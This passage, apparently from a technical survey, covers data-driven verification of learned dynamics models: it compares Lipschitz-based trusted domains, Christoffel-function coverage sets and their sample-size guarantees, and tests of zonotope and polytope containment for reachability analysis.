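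Chou and colleagues compared their planner with a version that stayed inside D but used the largest training error as a uniform bound. This version failed to find a plan in 19 of 50 trials with a simulated car and in all 65 trials with a planar quadrotor, because the allowance for error was so large that the trajectories and their margins no longer fit inside D. The uniform bound is too large at most samples, but it can be too small between them because it leaves out the term for distance.

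The same inequality can be used to choose r. If the application can tolerate an error of τ, the ball around sample i can have a radius of (τ − e_i)/L. With τ = 0.2 in the example above, the sample at 0 gets a radius of 0.95 and the sample at 1 gets a radius of 0.5. A sample with an error above τ gets no ball. The coverage set then consists of the points where the data limit the error to τ. But L has to be valid throughout the resulting balls, so the engineer still has to check it after choosing them.

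### Experiments with the trusted domain

Knuth and colleagues tested the trusted domain on a system with two states and two actions. They drew 9,000 training states from an L-shaped region and paired them with random actions. From 1,000 further samples, they estimated L at about 0.118, which gave an error bound of ε = 0.215. They then planned between 70 random pairs of start and goal and measured how far the true system deviated from each plan under feedback control. The largest deviation was 0.199, just inside the bound. For a baseline planner that ignored the trusted domain, it was 15.21.

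As with the quadrotor, this comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the baseline also skips the check that a correcting action exists. Without feedback, the plans inside the trusted domain did worse than the baseline, straying by 12.84 on average compared with 10.39. In the run that Knuth and colleagues illustrate, the system drifted to the edge of the trusted domain, left it and diverged, even though the plan stayed inside.

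One of Chou and colleagues' baselines comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. It keeps their error bound, which is valid only inside D, but lets the planner leave D. The true trajectories exceeded the predicted limits on deviation in 43 of 50 trials with the car and in all 65 with the quadrotor. The full method never exceeded its limits in these trials, and its average deviation was about 90 times smaller for both systems. The Lipschitz bound still provided some guidance outside D because it grows with distance from the samples. In a task with a simulated rope, it kept the baseline's plan close to the data while the rope passed through a narrow gap. After the gap, where there was more room for error, the plan drifted away from the data and the rope could no longer follow it.

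The bound is much tighter in some cases than in others. For the L-shaped data, the worst deviation reached 93% of ε. For Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor, the worst deviation was around 0.01, while ε was 0.134.

### The estimated Lipschitz constant

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of L. The true dynamics are known only at the samples, so no finite amount of data can rule out a steeper error between them. If the estimate is too low, ε is too low as well, and the containment test can pass when it should fail. In the one-dimensional example, if the true L were twice the estimate, the bound would rise from 0.186 to 0.256.

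Knuth and colleagues estimate L with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw batches of random pairs of points in D, divide the difference in error by the distance between the points for each pair, and record the largest ratio in each batch. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima. Their estimate is the fitted upper limit plus a margin, chosen so that the estimate exceeds the true constant with 97.5% probability. Their guarantee needs three such constants, and multiplying the probabilities gives about 93% overall.

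These probabilities hold only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the recorded maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, but it cannot detect a steep region that no sample has landed in. Suppose the domain is a four-dimensional box, and the model's error is smooth except in a region a tenth as wide as the box along each axis. The region fills 1/10,000 of the domain, so the chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss it is about 90%. The samples then have only gentle slopes between them, and the fit may look excellent.

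The method also needs independent samples of the true dynamics from D. Drawing them is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a running plant, where the engineer can't place the system in arbitrary states. Noise also invalidates the estimate, because two recordings with the same state and action but different outcomes give an infinite slope. If the dynamics jump, as when a robot's foot hits the ground, the error of a continuous model has no finite Lipschitz constant near the jump.

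The sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and g is a valid L for their difference, and published methods can rigorously bound the constant of a neural network. But the engineer still needs a bound on f from physics, and the sum ignores that a good model changes in nearly the same way as the true system. If f and g can each change by 1.2 per unit, the sum is 2.4, and the loop for selecting r fails even if the two functions are almost identical.

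### Choosing the radius first

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) reverse the order of the steps. They first fix the error they can tolerate, then calculate the radius, and finally place samples densely enough to achieve it. Their network imitates a model predictive controller instead of learning the dynamics. The controller is slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every step, but sampling is easier because they can evaluate it at any state.

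For a simulated chemical reactor with four states, Alsmeier and colleagues allow an error of 0.05, including 0.01 for training error. They add the Lipschitz constants of the original controller (3.15) and the network (3.5), so every state must lie within 0.04/6.65, or 0.0060, of a sample. They enforce the network's constant during training but estimate the controller's from slopes at 10,000 points, so the error bound still depends on a sampled estimate. The controller may also behave differently on either side of certain boundaries in the state space, so they point out that the nearby sample must also lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the state.

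They lay a grid over the bounding box of the states from which the controller works and keep the grid points that pass a membership check, which leaves 6,417,883 samples. In four dimensions, no point is farther from the nearest point of a regular grid than the grid's spacing, so the spacing can equal the ball radius, 0.0060. The states range over 0.4 on each axis, which gives about 67 points per axis and about 20 million in total. About a third of the box lies in the region where the controller works, which roughly accounts for the number of samples. Halving the radius would require 16 times as many.

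The network's largest error across 16,000 states visited in simulation was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the certified bound. Much of the sampling effort therefore went into ruling out errors that did not occur in the tests. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into parts so that one steep region does not determine the radius everywhere. The same idea would apply to learned dynamics, although the engineer would have to estimate a constant for each part.

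### Counting boxes

A grid of boxes is the simplest way to store a neighbourhood union. The engineer divides the joint space into cells and marks each cell that contains a sample. To test a point, the engineer rounds its coordinates to find its cell and checks whether that cell is marked, which takes the same time for any number of samples.

The strip around u = −0.5x shows the effect of grid resolution. With 20 cells per axis, its bounding rectangle has 400 cells. The strip touches 100 of them, which have a total area of 0.6, while the strip itself has an area of 0.4. With 200 cells per axis, the strip touches 7,000 of 40,000 cells, and their total area is 0.42. Increasing the resolution tenfold removes 90% of the excess area but requires 70 times as many cells.

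The number of boxes grows exponentially with dimension. For a system with five states and two actions, dividing each axis into 20 intervals gives 20^7, or 1.28 billion, boxes. Storing one bit per box takes 160 megabytes, which is still manageable. The quadrotor's 12 dimensions would give about 4 × 10^15 boxes and take 512 terabytes.

Storing only the marked cells, for example in a hash table, solves the storage problem, because there can be no more marked cells than samples, but the data problem remains. Random samples fill the last few cells very slowly, so marking all 1.28 billion cells would take about 28 billion uniform samples. Until then, the set has false gaps, which cause false alarms.

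Also marking the neighbours of each occupied cell closes many gaps, but a cell has 2,186 neighbours in 7 dimensions and 531,440 in 12. Marking neighbours also extends the set farther from the data. In a grid with cells of side s, a point in an occupied cell is at most s√d from a sample, while a point in a neighbouring cell may be up to 2s√d away. The engineer has to use these larger distances in the error bound.

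The shortage of data also affects balls. Nine million samples in 12 dimensions are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points per axis. Balls around the quadrotor's samples can cover the whole box the samples came from only if their combined volume is at least that of the box, which requires a radius of at least 0.32. The sampled angles span only 0.314 radians, so every ball would reach across the full range of angles, and the union could not be used to tell one sampled angle from another. Rescaling the axes would spread the coarseness more evenly but could not remove it.

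### Merging, thinning and search trees

Merging adjacent cells into larger boxes reduces the number of boxes without changing the set. In the coarse grid over the strip, each column has five marked cells, which form one tall box, so 100 cells become 20 boxes. In the fine grid, 7,000 cells become 200 boxes. A simple method merges cells along one axis and then joins neighbouring boxes that have the same extent along the other axes. Finding the smallest number of boxes is a hard combinatorial problem in general, but a good merge is usually enough.

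Merging works best when the edges of the data run parallel to the axes. The strip is diagonal, so every column still needs its own box. In the coordinates x and v = u + 0.5x, the strip is a rectangle, so one box is enough. Merging helps less in high dimensions if the data has slanted or curved edges, because most cells are near an edge. In a grid with 20 cells along each of seven axes, 52% of the cells lie in the outermost layer.

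A related approach starts with one large box and repeatedly halves any box that is only partly full, until each box is full, empty or of the smallest permitted size. This gives large boxes in the interior and small ones at the edge. With both methods, including even a few empty cells to make a neater box is unsafe, because it adds regions without samples to the coverage set.

Thinning reduces the number of balls by keeping a sample only if it is farther than some distance η from all those already kept. This helps most when the samples crowd together, as they do near x = 0 when a system settles there. The remaining balls form a subset of the original union, so thinning can cause false alarms but never a false pass. Every discarded sample lies within η of a kept one, so the set loses at most a layer of thickness η around its edges and gaps. The discarded samples should stay in the calculation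 of e, because they may have larger errors than their neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour trees keep all the samples but avoid comparing a query with each one. A k-d tree splits the samples at the median of one coordinate, then splits each half at the median of another, and so on. Nine million samples take about 23 levels. The search follows the splits down to a small group of samples. On the way back up, it checks another branch only if that branch could contain a closer sample. To test membership in the union, it can stop as soon as it finds a sample within r.

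The tree can also compute the position-dependent bound if each branch stores the smallest training error among its samples. The search can then skip a branch if this error plus L times the distance to the branch is at least as large as the best bound found so far.

In low dimensions, a query visits only a tiny part of the tree. In high dimensions, most branches could contain a closer sample, so the search approaches a full pass through the data. As a rule of thumb, a k-d tree needs many more than 2^d samples to be useful. Nine million samples is far above 2^12 (4,096) but far below 2^36 (about 69 billion), so the tree would help little for a quadrotor model with three past steps as input. Each query also checks only one point, whereas a reachable set may lie across thousands of balls without fitting inside any one of them.

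## Sublevel sets of fitted functions

A union of balls can follow data of almost any shape, but it may need as many balls as there are samples. A sublevel set can also have notches, holes and separate parts, but it needs only one inequality to describe it. For example, (z² − 1)² ≤ 0.25 holds when z² is between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives two intervals, one around −1 and one around 1. Raising the threshold above 1 joins them. If x² + u² replaces z², the original inequality describes a ring.

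To represent coverage with a sublevel set, the engineer needs a function that is low where there are samples and high elsewhere. The inverse Christoffel function is a polynomial with this property, and computing it takes one pass through the data and one matrix inversion.

### The inverse Christoffel function

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, use it to estimate a reachable set from simulated end states. For state-action samples z_1, …, z_N in d dimensions, the same construction gives a coverage set:

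1. Pick a degree k. Let v(z) be the vector of all monomials (products of powers of the coordinates) of degree at most k, including the constant 1. For z = (x, u) and k = 2, this is (1, x, u, x², xu, u²). In general it has s = (d + k choose d) entries.
2. Compute the moment matrix M, the average of v(z_i) v(z_i)ᵀ over all samples.
3. Invert M and let C(z) = v(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(z), a polynomial of degree 2k.
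4. Let α be the largest value of C at any sample. The coverage set contains every z with C(z) ≤ α.

*Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) gives an equivalent definition that shows why C is low near the data. Among all polynomials P of degree at most k with P(z) = 1, find the one whose square has the smallest average over the samples. That average is 1/C(z). If z is far from the samples, P can equal 1 at z and stay close to zero at every sample, so C(z) is large. When samples surround z, a polynomial of limited degree cannot fall quickly enough from 1 to be close to zero at all of them, so C(z) stays small.

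### Degree one by hand

Take the samples 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 from earlier. With k = 1, v(z) = (1, z). The samples have a mean of 2.8 and a mean square of 13.2, so M has the rows (1, 2.8) and (2.8, 13.2). Its determinant is 13.2 − 2.8² = 5.36, which is the variance. Inverting M gives

C(z) = (13.2 − 5.6z + z²)/5.36 = 1 + (z − 2.8)²/5.36.

The function's largest value over the samples is 2.91, at z = 6, so the coverage set is the interval from −0.4 to 6, centred at the mean.

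The same happens in any dimension. As Devonport and colleagues note, C stays the same if another basis of the same polynomials replaces the monomials, so one can measure z from the sample mean c. The moment matrix then splits into the number 1 and the covariance matrix Σ, and

C(z) = 1 + (z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c).

At degree one, this is one plus the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the sublevel set is the covariance ellipsoid, scaled to contain all samples. For the strip around u = −0.5x, it is the ellipse of area 0.63.

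### Higher degrees

With k = 2, the five samples give a single interval from 0 to about 6.05. With k = 3, the set splits into two pieces, from −0.02 to 3.11 and from 4.95 to 6, so it leaves out most of the gap between 2 and 5. Higher degrees also remove the central symmetry that limits ellipsoids and zonotopes.

The improvement can be slow, because the threshold α must be high enough to include the most extreme sample. For the evenly filled strip, which has an area of 0.4, going from k = 1 to k = 2 reduces the set's area only from 0.63 to 0.57. The corners still determine α, so the set bulges out along the sides.

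Devonport and colleagues use k = 10 for the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two states. Their set follows the edge of 156,626 simulated end states and leaves out an empty region in the middle of them. Tebjou and colleagues test on four separate squares with 10,000 samples. At k = 6, the set wrongly included 49.5% of the test points outside the squares. This fell to 39.5% at k = 10, 11.7% at k = 15 and 7.2% at k = 18. The local outlier factor, a score that compares the density of samples around a point with the density around its neighbours, did better, at 3.4%. But it did much worse than the Christoffel polynomial when they added outliers to the training samples.

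*The empirical Christoffel function with applications in data analysis* (Lasserre and Pauwels, 2017) shows how to choose thresholds so that the set converges to the distribution's support as the degree k grows, provided that the true distribution is known. For a fixed k, the function computed from N samples converges to the true one as N grows. An engineer has to raise k and N together, and *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) points out that the earlier work contains no explicit rule for choosing k from N.

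High degrees are practical only in low dimensions. For the quadrotor, which has 12 dimensions, v(z) has 91 entries at k = 2, 1,820 at k = 4 and 646,646 at k = 10. At k = 10, the moment matrix would need more than 3 terabytes.

### Polynomial sets of minimum volume

The Christoffel polynomial depends on where the samples are dense. Dabbene and Henrion instead search for the smallest polynomial sublevel set that contains the samples, which generalises the minimum-volume ellipsoid. Such a set has no simple volume formula, so they minimise an upper bound on the volume.

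Let B be a box that contains the data. The method fits a polynomial p that is at least 0 everywhere in B and at least 1 at every sample z_i. The coverage set is the part of B where p(z) ≥ 1, which is the sublevel set of 2 − p with threshold 1. Since p is at least 1 on this set and nonnegative elsewhere in B, its integral over B is at least the set's volume. The integral is linear in the coefficients of p, and so is each condition p(z_i) ≥ 1.

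The remaining condition, p ≥ 0 on B, involves infinitely many points, and sum-of-squares optimisation replaces it with a finite one. A sum of squared polynomials is never negative. If inequalities b_j(z) ≥ 0 describe the box, it is therefore enough to find sums of squares r_0, r_1, … such that

p = r_0 + r_1 b_1 + r_2 b_2 + …

Searching for sums of squares of a given degree amounts to searching for positive semidefinite matrices, which is a convex problem.

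For example, let the samples be −0.5 and 0.5, let B run from −1 to 1, and let p have degree 2. The best polynomial is p(z) = (4/3)(1 − z²), which has the required form with r_0 = 0, r_1 = 4/3 and b_1 = 1 − z². It equals 1 at both samples, so the set is the interval between them, which has length 1. The integral of p over B is 1.78, so it is a loose bound on that length. In general, minimising the integral doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

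When there are many samples, Dabbene and Henrion suggest requiring p ≥ 0 only on a dense grid in B, which turns the search into a linear program. The polynomial may then be negative between grid points, but the set still contains every sample.

Too high a degree can make the set too small to be useful. When polynomials are fitted to the three samples −0.5, 0 and 0.25, the set is one interval at degree 2, two at degree 7 and three at degree 17, and by degree 26 the three intervals have shrunk further towards the samples. This is the correct limit, because a finite set of points has no volume, but nearly every containment test would fail with a coverage set made of tiny regions around the samples. The degree therefore has a similar role to the radius in a union of balls, although it is harder to interpret.

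Other fitted functions can replace the polynomial. *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (Thorpe, Ortiz and Oishi, 2020) describes a kernel classifier, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a neural score to a system with 8,192 state variables.

### How many samples

The Christoffel set contains every sample used to fit it, but new samples from the same distribution may fall outside. Devonport and colleagues bound this share. Let m = (d + 2k choose d) be the number of coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k. If

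N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + m ln(40/ε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the set misses at most a share ε of the distribution. They write "log", but the logarithm is natural. Their Duffing example has ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and natural logarithms reproduce their sample size of 156,626, while base 10 would give 68,022.

For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.001 and k = 2, three dimensions give m = 35 and require 24,226 samples, while seven dimensions give m = 330 and require 221,422. Almost all of the sample requirement comes from m, so reducing δ a millionfold, to 10⁻⁹, adds only 6% to the number for three dimensions. In the quadrotor's 12 dimensions, k = 2 requires 1.2 million samples and k = 3 requires 12.4 million, which is more than the nine million in that dataset.

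Simpler shapes need far fewer samples. For the same ε and δ, the ellipsoid formula in *DaDRA* (Mejia, Devonport and Arcak, 2021), a software library for estimating reachable sets from data, gives 504 samples in three dimensions and 1,326 in seven.

Dropping coordinates also reduces the number of samples needed. Devonport and colleagues needed 2,009,600 samples for a quadrotor model with six states, but only 32,292 when they estimated just its horizontal position and altitude. Dropping the other states is reasonable when a safety requirement concerns only those two. A coverage set, however, has to keep every coordinate the model takes as input, for the same reason it has to keep the action.

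These numbers appear to be conservative. In the Duffing example, about one in 46,052 new samples fell outside the set, although the bound allowed 5%.

### The disputed proof

The proof uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of sets can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. The VC dimension is at most m for sets defined by one inequality on a polynomial of degree 2k. A theorem from learning theory then gives the sample size.

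Tebjou and colleagues restate the result as a conjecture because they believe the proof neglects a dependence. The same samples determine both the polynomial and the threshold, so the set contains those samples by construction.

If a set fixed in advance misses more than ε of the distribution, the chance that n independent samples all fall inside it is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. This calculation is invalid when the samples determine the set. But VC bounds normally hold for every set in the class at once, including whichever one the data select, which is why they include the large factor m. If the theorem is read this way, it covers a set chosen from the samples, and the objection fails. Devonport and colleagues leave some doubt about this reading because they state the borrowed theorem for "a set" in the class and do not discuss the set's dependence on the samples.

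The repair that Tebjou and colleagues propose is useful either way. They compute M from one part of the data, the training set, and take α as the largest value of C on a separate calibration set of n samples. The calibration samples have no influence on the polynomial, so the simple argument applies to them. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n),

whatever the dimension or degree. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, 135 calibration samples are enough, compared with 24,226 or 221,422 under the earlier formula. The training set must still contain at least s samples for M to be invertible, and usually many more for the polynomial to follow the data. If it is too small, the guarantee still holds, but the set may be loose. Tebjou and colleagues repeated their four-squares test 1,000 times with 200 calibration samples each, and the missed share exceeded 2% in six runs.

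This guarantee is stronger than the usual one in conformal prediction, which holds only on average over calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that coverage varies randomly from one calibration set to another and describes it with a beta distribution. With 135 samples and the threshold at the maximum, the average missed share is about 0.7%, but one calibration set in a thousand misses more than 5%.

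If the calibration set may contain up to p outliers, Tebjou and colleagues use the value ranked p + 1 from the top as the threshold, which weakens the bound. With 1,000 calibration samples, of which at most 5% are outliers, the set misses at most 6% of the distribution with 84% confidence.

They also give a version that uses all samples for both purposes, by adding each query point to the data before computing C. With 1,000 samples and k = 15, this version guaranteed a smaller missed share, about 0.5% compared with 2.2% when the data were split. But it wrongly included 46.6% of the points outside the squares, compared with 12.7% for splitting, so it is the worse choice for a coverage set.

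Other proofs also avoid the large factor m. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the data shift a probability distribution over candidate sets. For the Duffing oscillator with ε = 0.1, this took 11,000 samples instead of 70,307. The threshold has to be fixed in advance. The average of C over the distribution is s, which is 66 in this example, but the paper takes it to be m, which is 231, and therefore suggests a threshold of m/ε. This is 3.5 times as high as the argument requires, and in a coverage set the excess can admit regions without data. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) provides another guarantee for Christoffel sets with α set to the training maximum.

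### Probability and distance

These bounds, like those for the calibrated ellipsoids and zonotopes, limit how much of the distribution the set misses but not how much empty space it contains. In the four-squares test with 2,000 calibration samples, Tebjou and colleagues guarantee that the set misses at most about 0.2% of the distribution for every function they tried. Yet the set from an isolation forest, which scores a point by how quickly random cuts separate it from the samples, contained 92.9% of the points outside the squares.

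A low value of C also does not mean that a sample is nearby. With the five samples and k = 3, the coverage set includes 3.1, which is 1.1 from the nearest sample, and excludes 4.9, which is 0.1 from one. An engineer who wants to bound the model's error by L times the distance to a sample must therefore compute that distance separately.

Some results translate probability into geometry under further assumptions. If the distribution has a density of at least c throughout its region, a set that misses a share ε of the probability misses a volume of at most ε/c. The evenly filled strip has a density of 2.5, so a set that misses 5% of the probability misses an area of at most 0.02. This bound limits only the volume the set leaves out, not any extra volume it includes. Huang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind by assuming a minimum density for the initial states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based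 Reachability* (2026) identifies geometric, dynamical and density conditions under which covering most of the probability also gives accuracy in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set.

The bounds also require independent samples, so 135 successive states from a single run do not provide the guarantee above. Like Zhang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues calibrate each time step with one state per trajectory. An engineer with recorded runs should likewise count independent runs instead of time steps.

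### When the matrix inversion fails

In exact arithmetic, the units of the coordinates do not affect the set. On a computer, they can make the result meaningless.

M is invertible only if there are at least s samples and they do not all satisfy the same polynomial equation of degree k or less. Samples recorded under u = −0.5x without a disturbance all satisfy u + 0.5x = 0, so M is singular at every degree, however many samples there are. Devonport and colleagues add a small number σ² to each diagonal entry of M, which makes it invertible and generally improves the numerical behaviour. But σ then determines the thickness of the set, and these samples give no basis for choosing it. If they are spread evenly from x = −1 to 1 and k = 1, the set at x = 0 includes actions up to 0.02 from the line with σ = 0.01, and up to 0.19 from it with σ = 0.1.

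An invertible matrix can still be ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny rounding errors in it cause large errors in its inverse. The condition number measures how much these errors can grow. Suppose one coordinate is a temperature T spread evenly between 300 and 310 kelvin, and k = 2. Over such a narrow range, 1, T and T² are almost linearly dependent, and M has a condition number of about 10¹⁸. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so the computed inverse may have no correct digits. Rescaling T to run from −1 to 1 reduces the condition number to 14.

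Even after rescaling, the condition number rises again as the degree increases. Replacing the monomials with products of Legendre polynomials helps, because these are orthogonal on a box. With suitable scaling, M is then close to the identity matrix if the samples fill the box evenly. If the samples form a thin diagonal strip, the engineer should first align the strip with the axes and rescale the data.

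Failure need not produce an error message, but C has properties that the engineer can check when σ = 0:

- C is at least 1 everywhere, because the constant polynomial P = 1 is always among the candidates in the definition of 1/C. A smaller or negative value is a numerical error.
- The average of C over the training samples is exactly s.
- C is at most N at each training sample, because a polynomial that equals 1 there has an average square of at least 1/N.
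- Recomputing the set after rescaling the axes gives the same set.

Negative values of C are especially dangerous because they lie below any valid threshold, so the test would count points with such values as covered even if they are far from all data. Checks at the samples cannot detect these errors elsewhere, so the engineer should also evaluate C at points well outside the data, where it should be far above α.

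## Testing containment in a convex set or a sublevel set

Testing whether one state-action pair lies in a coverage set C usually takes little computation, but a verifier has to test infinitely many pairs at once. The method depends on the shape of C. The tests below are for a single convex set or sublevel set, since a union can contain a reachable set that no single member contains.

### One step of the verification

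Let R̂_k be the computed set of states at step k, with R̂_0 = R_0. As with the union of balls, the verifier tests each set and then enlarges the next one, repeating these steps:

1. Enclose the controller's output over R̂_k to get Ŝ_k, a set that contains (x, π(x)) for every x in R̂_k.
2. Test whether Ŝ_k lies inside C, and stop if the test fails.
3. Propagate Ŝ_k through the learned model to get a set that contains g(x, u) for every pair in Ŝ_k.
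4. Enlarge that set by ε in every direction to get R̂_{k+1}, where ε bounds the model's error everywhere in C, like the Lipschitz bound for the union of balls.

If every test passes, the real system's state x_k lies in R̂_k at every step k, by induction. The real starting state lies in R̂_0 by assumption. Suppose x_k lies in R̂_k. Then the pair (x_k, π(x_k)) lies in Ŝ_k and, because the test passed, also in C. The error bound therefore applies to this pair, so the real next state is within ε of the prediction g(x_k, π(x_k)). The propagated set contains that prediction, so the enlarged set R̂_{k+1} contains the real next state.

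Using the error bound to show that the system stays where the bound holds is not circular, because the set R̂_k depends only on the tests at steps 0 to k − 1. If the test at step 5 fails, R̂_5 still contains the real state, but the next prediction has no guaranteed error bound. The tests at steps 0 to K − 1 are therefore enough to verify the states up to step K.

If C has no error bound, the verifier has to skip step 4, and the sets then describe only the learned model. Shen and Chou state that their own guarantees have this limitation and suggest adding a calibrated error bound, for example from conformal prediction. Such a bound holds only with a certain probability, and that probability has to apply to all the steps together.

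### Keeping each action with its state

Suppose C is the strip u = −0.5x ± 0.1, R̂_k is the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and the controller is u = −0.45x. The true state-action set is the line segment from (0.2, −0.09) to (0.6, −0.27). Along this segment, the deviation from the middle of the strip, u + 0.5x, equals 0.05x and ranges from 0.01 to 0.03. The strip includes deviations of up to 0.1, so the segment lies well inside it.

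A tool that bounds the action separately finds u between −0.27 and −0.09 and returns the product of the two intervals. This rectangle includes the corners (0.6, −0.09), where the deviation is 0.21, and (0.2, −0.27), where it is −0.17. About 24% of the rectangle lies outside the strip, so the test fails, even though the controller can't produce any pair there. The rectangle also makes the next reachable set too wide, as separate bounds did in the first example with x + u.

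### Affine and Taylor-model enclosures

The verifier can keep the link between state and action by using an affine enclosure of the controller, π(x) = Wx + b + e, where each component e_i of the unknown remainder lies between −ē_i and ē_i. If R̂_k is a zonotope with centre c and generators g_1, …, g_p, then Ŝ_k is a zonotope with centre (c, Wc + b). Its generators are (g_j, W g_j) for every j, plus one generator of length ē_i along the axis of each action component i.

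The coefficient of the generator (g_j, W g_j) moves the state and the action together. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022) gives the generators of a product of zonotopes as a block-diagonal matrix. So if one zonotope bounds the state and the other bounds the action, each generator moves only one of them.

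For a network built from linear functions and the operation max(0, t), only the maximum needs an approximation. If t runs from a negative value ℓ to a positive value h, then max(0, t) lies between st and st − sℓ, with s = h/(h − ℓ). Take the controller

π(x) = −0.4x − 0.1 max(0, x − 0.4)

on the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. Here t = x − 0.4 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so s = 0.5 and the maximum lies between 0.5t and 0.5t + 0.1. Substituting these bounds gives u = −0.45x + 0.015, with a remainder of at most 0.005. The set Ŝ_k is then a thin parallelogram with centre (0.4, −0.165) and generators (0.2, −0.09) and (0, 0.005).

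A Taylor model is a polynomial in the uncertain variables plus an interval for the remainder. A degree-one Taylor model is an affine enclosure. A higher-degree model can approximate a curved controller more closely, but Ŝ_k then has curved edges, and the verifier has to enclose it in a zonotope before using most of the tests below.

The upper and lower linear bounds on a network usually have different slopes. Shen and Chou give both bounds the same slope, so the output is again a linear Taylor model that they can pass on to the dynamics. Similar earlier tools typically convert the set to intervals between the network and the dynamics, which discards the link between state and action. In tests on a quadrotor with known equations, the tool immrax returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95% of cases. Immrax uses intervals throughout, so the lost link only partly explains this result.

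The links should also include the model error. Enlarging a zonotope by ε adds one generator per state variable. The controller also reacts to this part of the state, so at the next step each of these generators needs an action component W g_j, like all the others.

### Coverage sets in half-space form

Suppose C contains every z with a_i·z ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, m. From here on, c and g_1, …, g_p are the centre and generators of Ŝ_k in the joint space of states and actions. Then Ŝ_k lies inside C exactly when

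a_i·c + |a_i·g_1| + … + |a_i·g_p| ≤ b_i for every i.

The left side is the largest value of a_i·z over the zonotope, because each coefficient can take whichever sign makes its term positive. The test is exact and takes m(p + 1) inner products, with no optimisation.

The upper edge of the strip has a = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.1. For the parallelogram, the left side is 0.035 + |0.1 − 0.09| + 0.005 = 0.05, so the test passes. For the rectangle, it is 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.21, so the test fails. The contributions of the state and the action nearly cancel in the parallelogram's first generator, but in the rectangle they belong to separate generators, so their absolute values add.

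If the reachability tool returns a general polytope in half-space form, finding the largest value of a_i·z takes one linear program per inequality. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) combines these into a single linear program, which is also exact. Solving the separate programs is often faster, but an engineer can add the combined version as a constraint when designing a controller.

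The verifier can also bound b_i − a_i·(x, π(x)) directly over the states, without first computing Ŝ_k. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN works backwards from the expression it bounds, so its result can be tighter than one from a zonotope, which has to enclose the set in every direction.

### Convex hulls of samples

A rotated box has only 2d inequalities, but the hull of many samples may have too many facets to list. If the hull is kept in vertex form, the exact test checks every corner of Ŝ_k with the linear program for membership. Because the hull is convex, it contains all of Ŝ_k if it contains every corner. But a zonotope with 24 generators in 12 dimensions can have 8,388,608 corners.

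According to Sadraddini and Tedrake, Freund and Orlin proved that testing whether a polytope in half-space form lies inside one in vertex form is co-NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this case, and none is likely to exist, although a single point of the first polytope outside the second is enough to prove that containment fails. The other three combinations of the two forms can be tested in polynomial time. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, report that the problem stays hard for a zonotope inside the convex hull of a centrally symmetric set of points. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the answer to within some constant factor.

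A cheaper test looks for sample weights that vary linearly across Ŝ_k. Every point of Ŝ_k has the form c + ξ_1 g_1 + … + ξ_p g_p, with each ξ_j between −1 and 1. Let sample z_i have the weight s_i + t_i1 ξ_1 + … + t_ip ξ_p. These weights prove containment if

- the s_i sum to 1 and, for every j, the t_ij sum to 0 over the samples
- the sum of s_i z_i is c and, for every j, the sum of t_ij z_i is g_j
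- s_i ≥ |t_i1| + … + |t_ip| for every i, which keeps every weight nonnegative.

This is a linear program with p + 1 unknowns per sample. It follows from a general theorem by Sadraddini and Tedrake if we write the hull as a linear image of the set of possible weights. Their ready-made encoding for convex hulls does not work here because, as they point out, when the hull is formed from single points, the encoding can verify containment only for a reachable set that is a single point.

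The test with linear weights is exact when Ŝ_k is a line segment, because the weights can change linearly from one end to the other. With more generators, it can be far too strict. If the samples fill a cube in d dimensions, the test can verify a smaller cube with the same centre and orientation only if its sides are at most 1/d as long. In 12 dimensions, a cube with sides half as long would fail. The engineer can leave out samples to shrink the program, and a pass remains valid because the hull only gets smaller.

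### Zonotopes inside zonotopes

Let C be a zonotope with centre q and generators h_1, …, h_l. Sadraddini and Tedrake try to write each generator of Ŝ_k, and the offset between the centres, as a combination of the generators of C:

g_j = Γ_1j h_1 + … + Γ_lj h_l for every j,

c − q = β_1 h_1 + … + β_l h_l,

|β_i| + |Γ_i1| + … + |Γ_ip| ≤ 1 for every i.

If such coefficients exist, every point of Ŝ_k can be written with a total coefficient between −1 and 1 on each h_i, so Ŝ_k lies in C. Finding the coefficients means solving a linear program with l(p + 1) unknowns.

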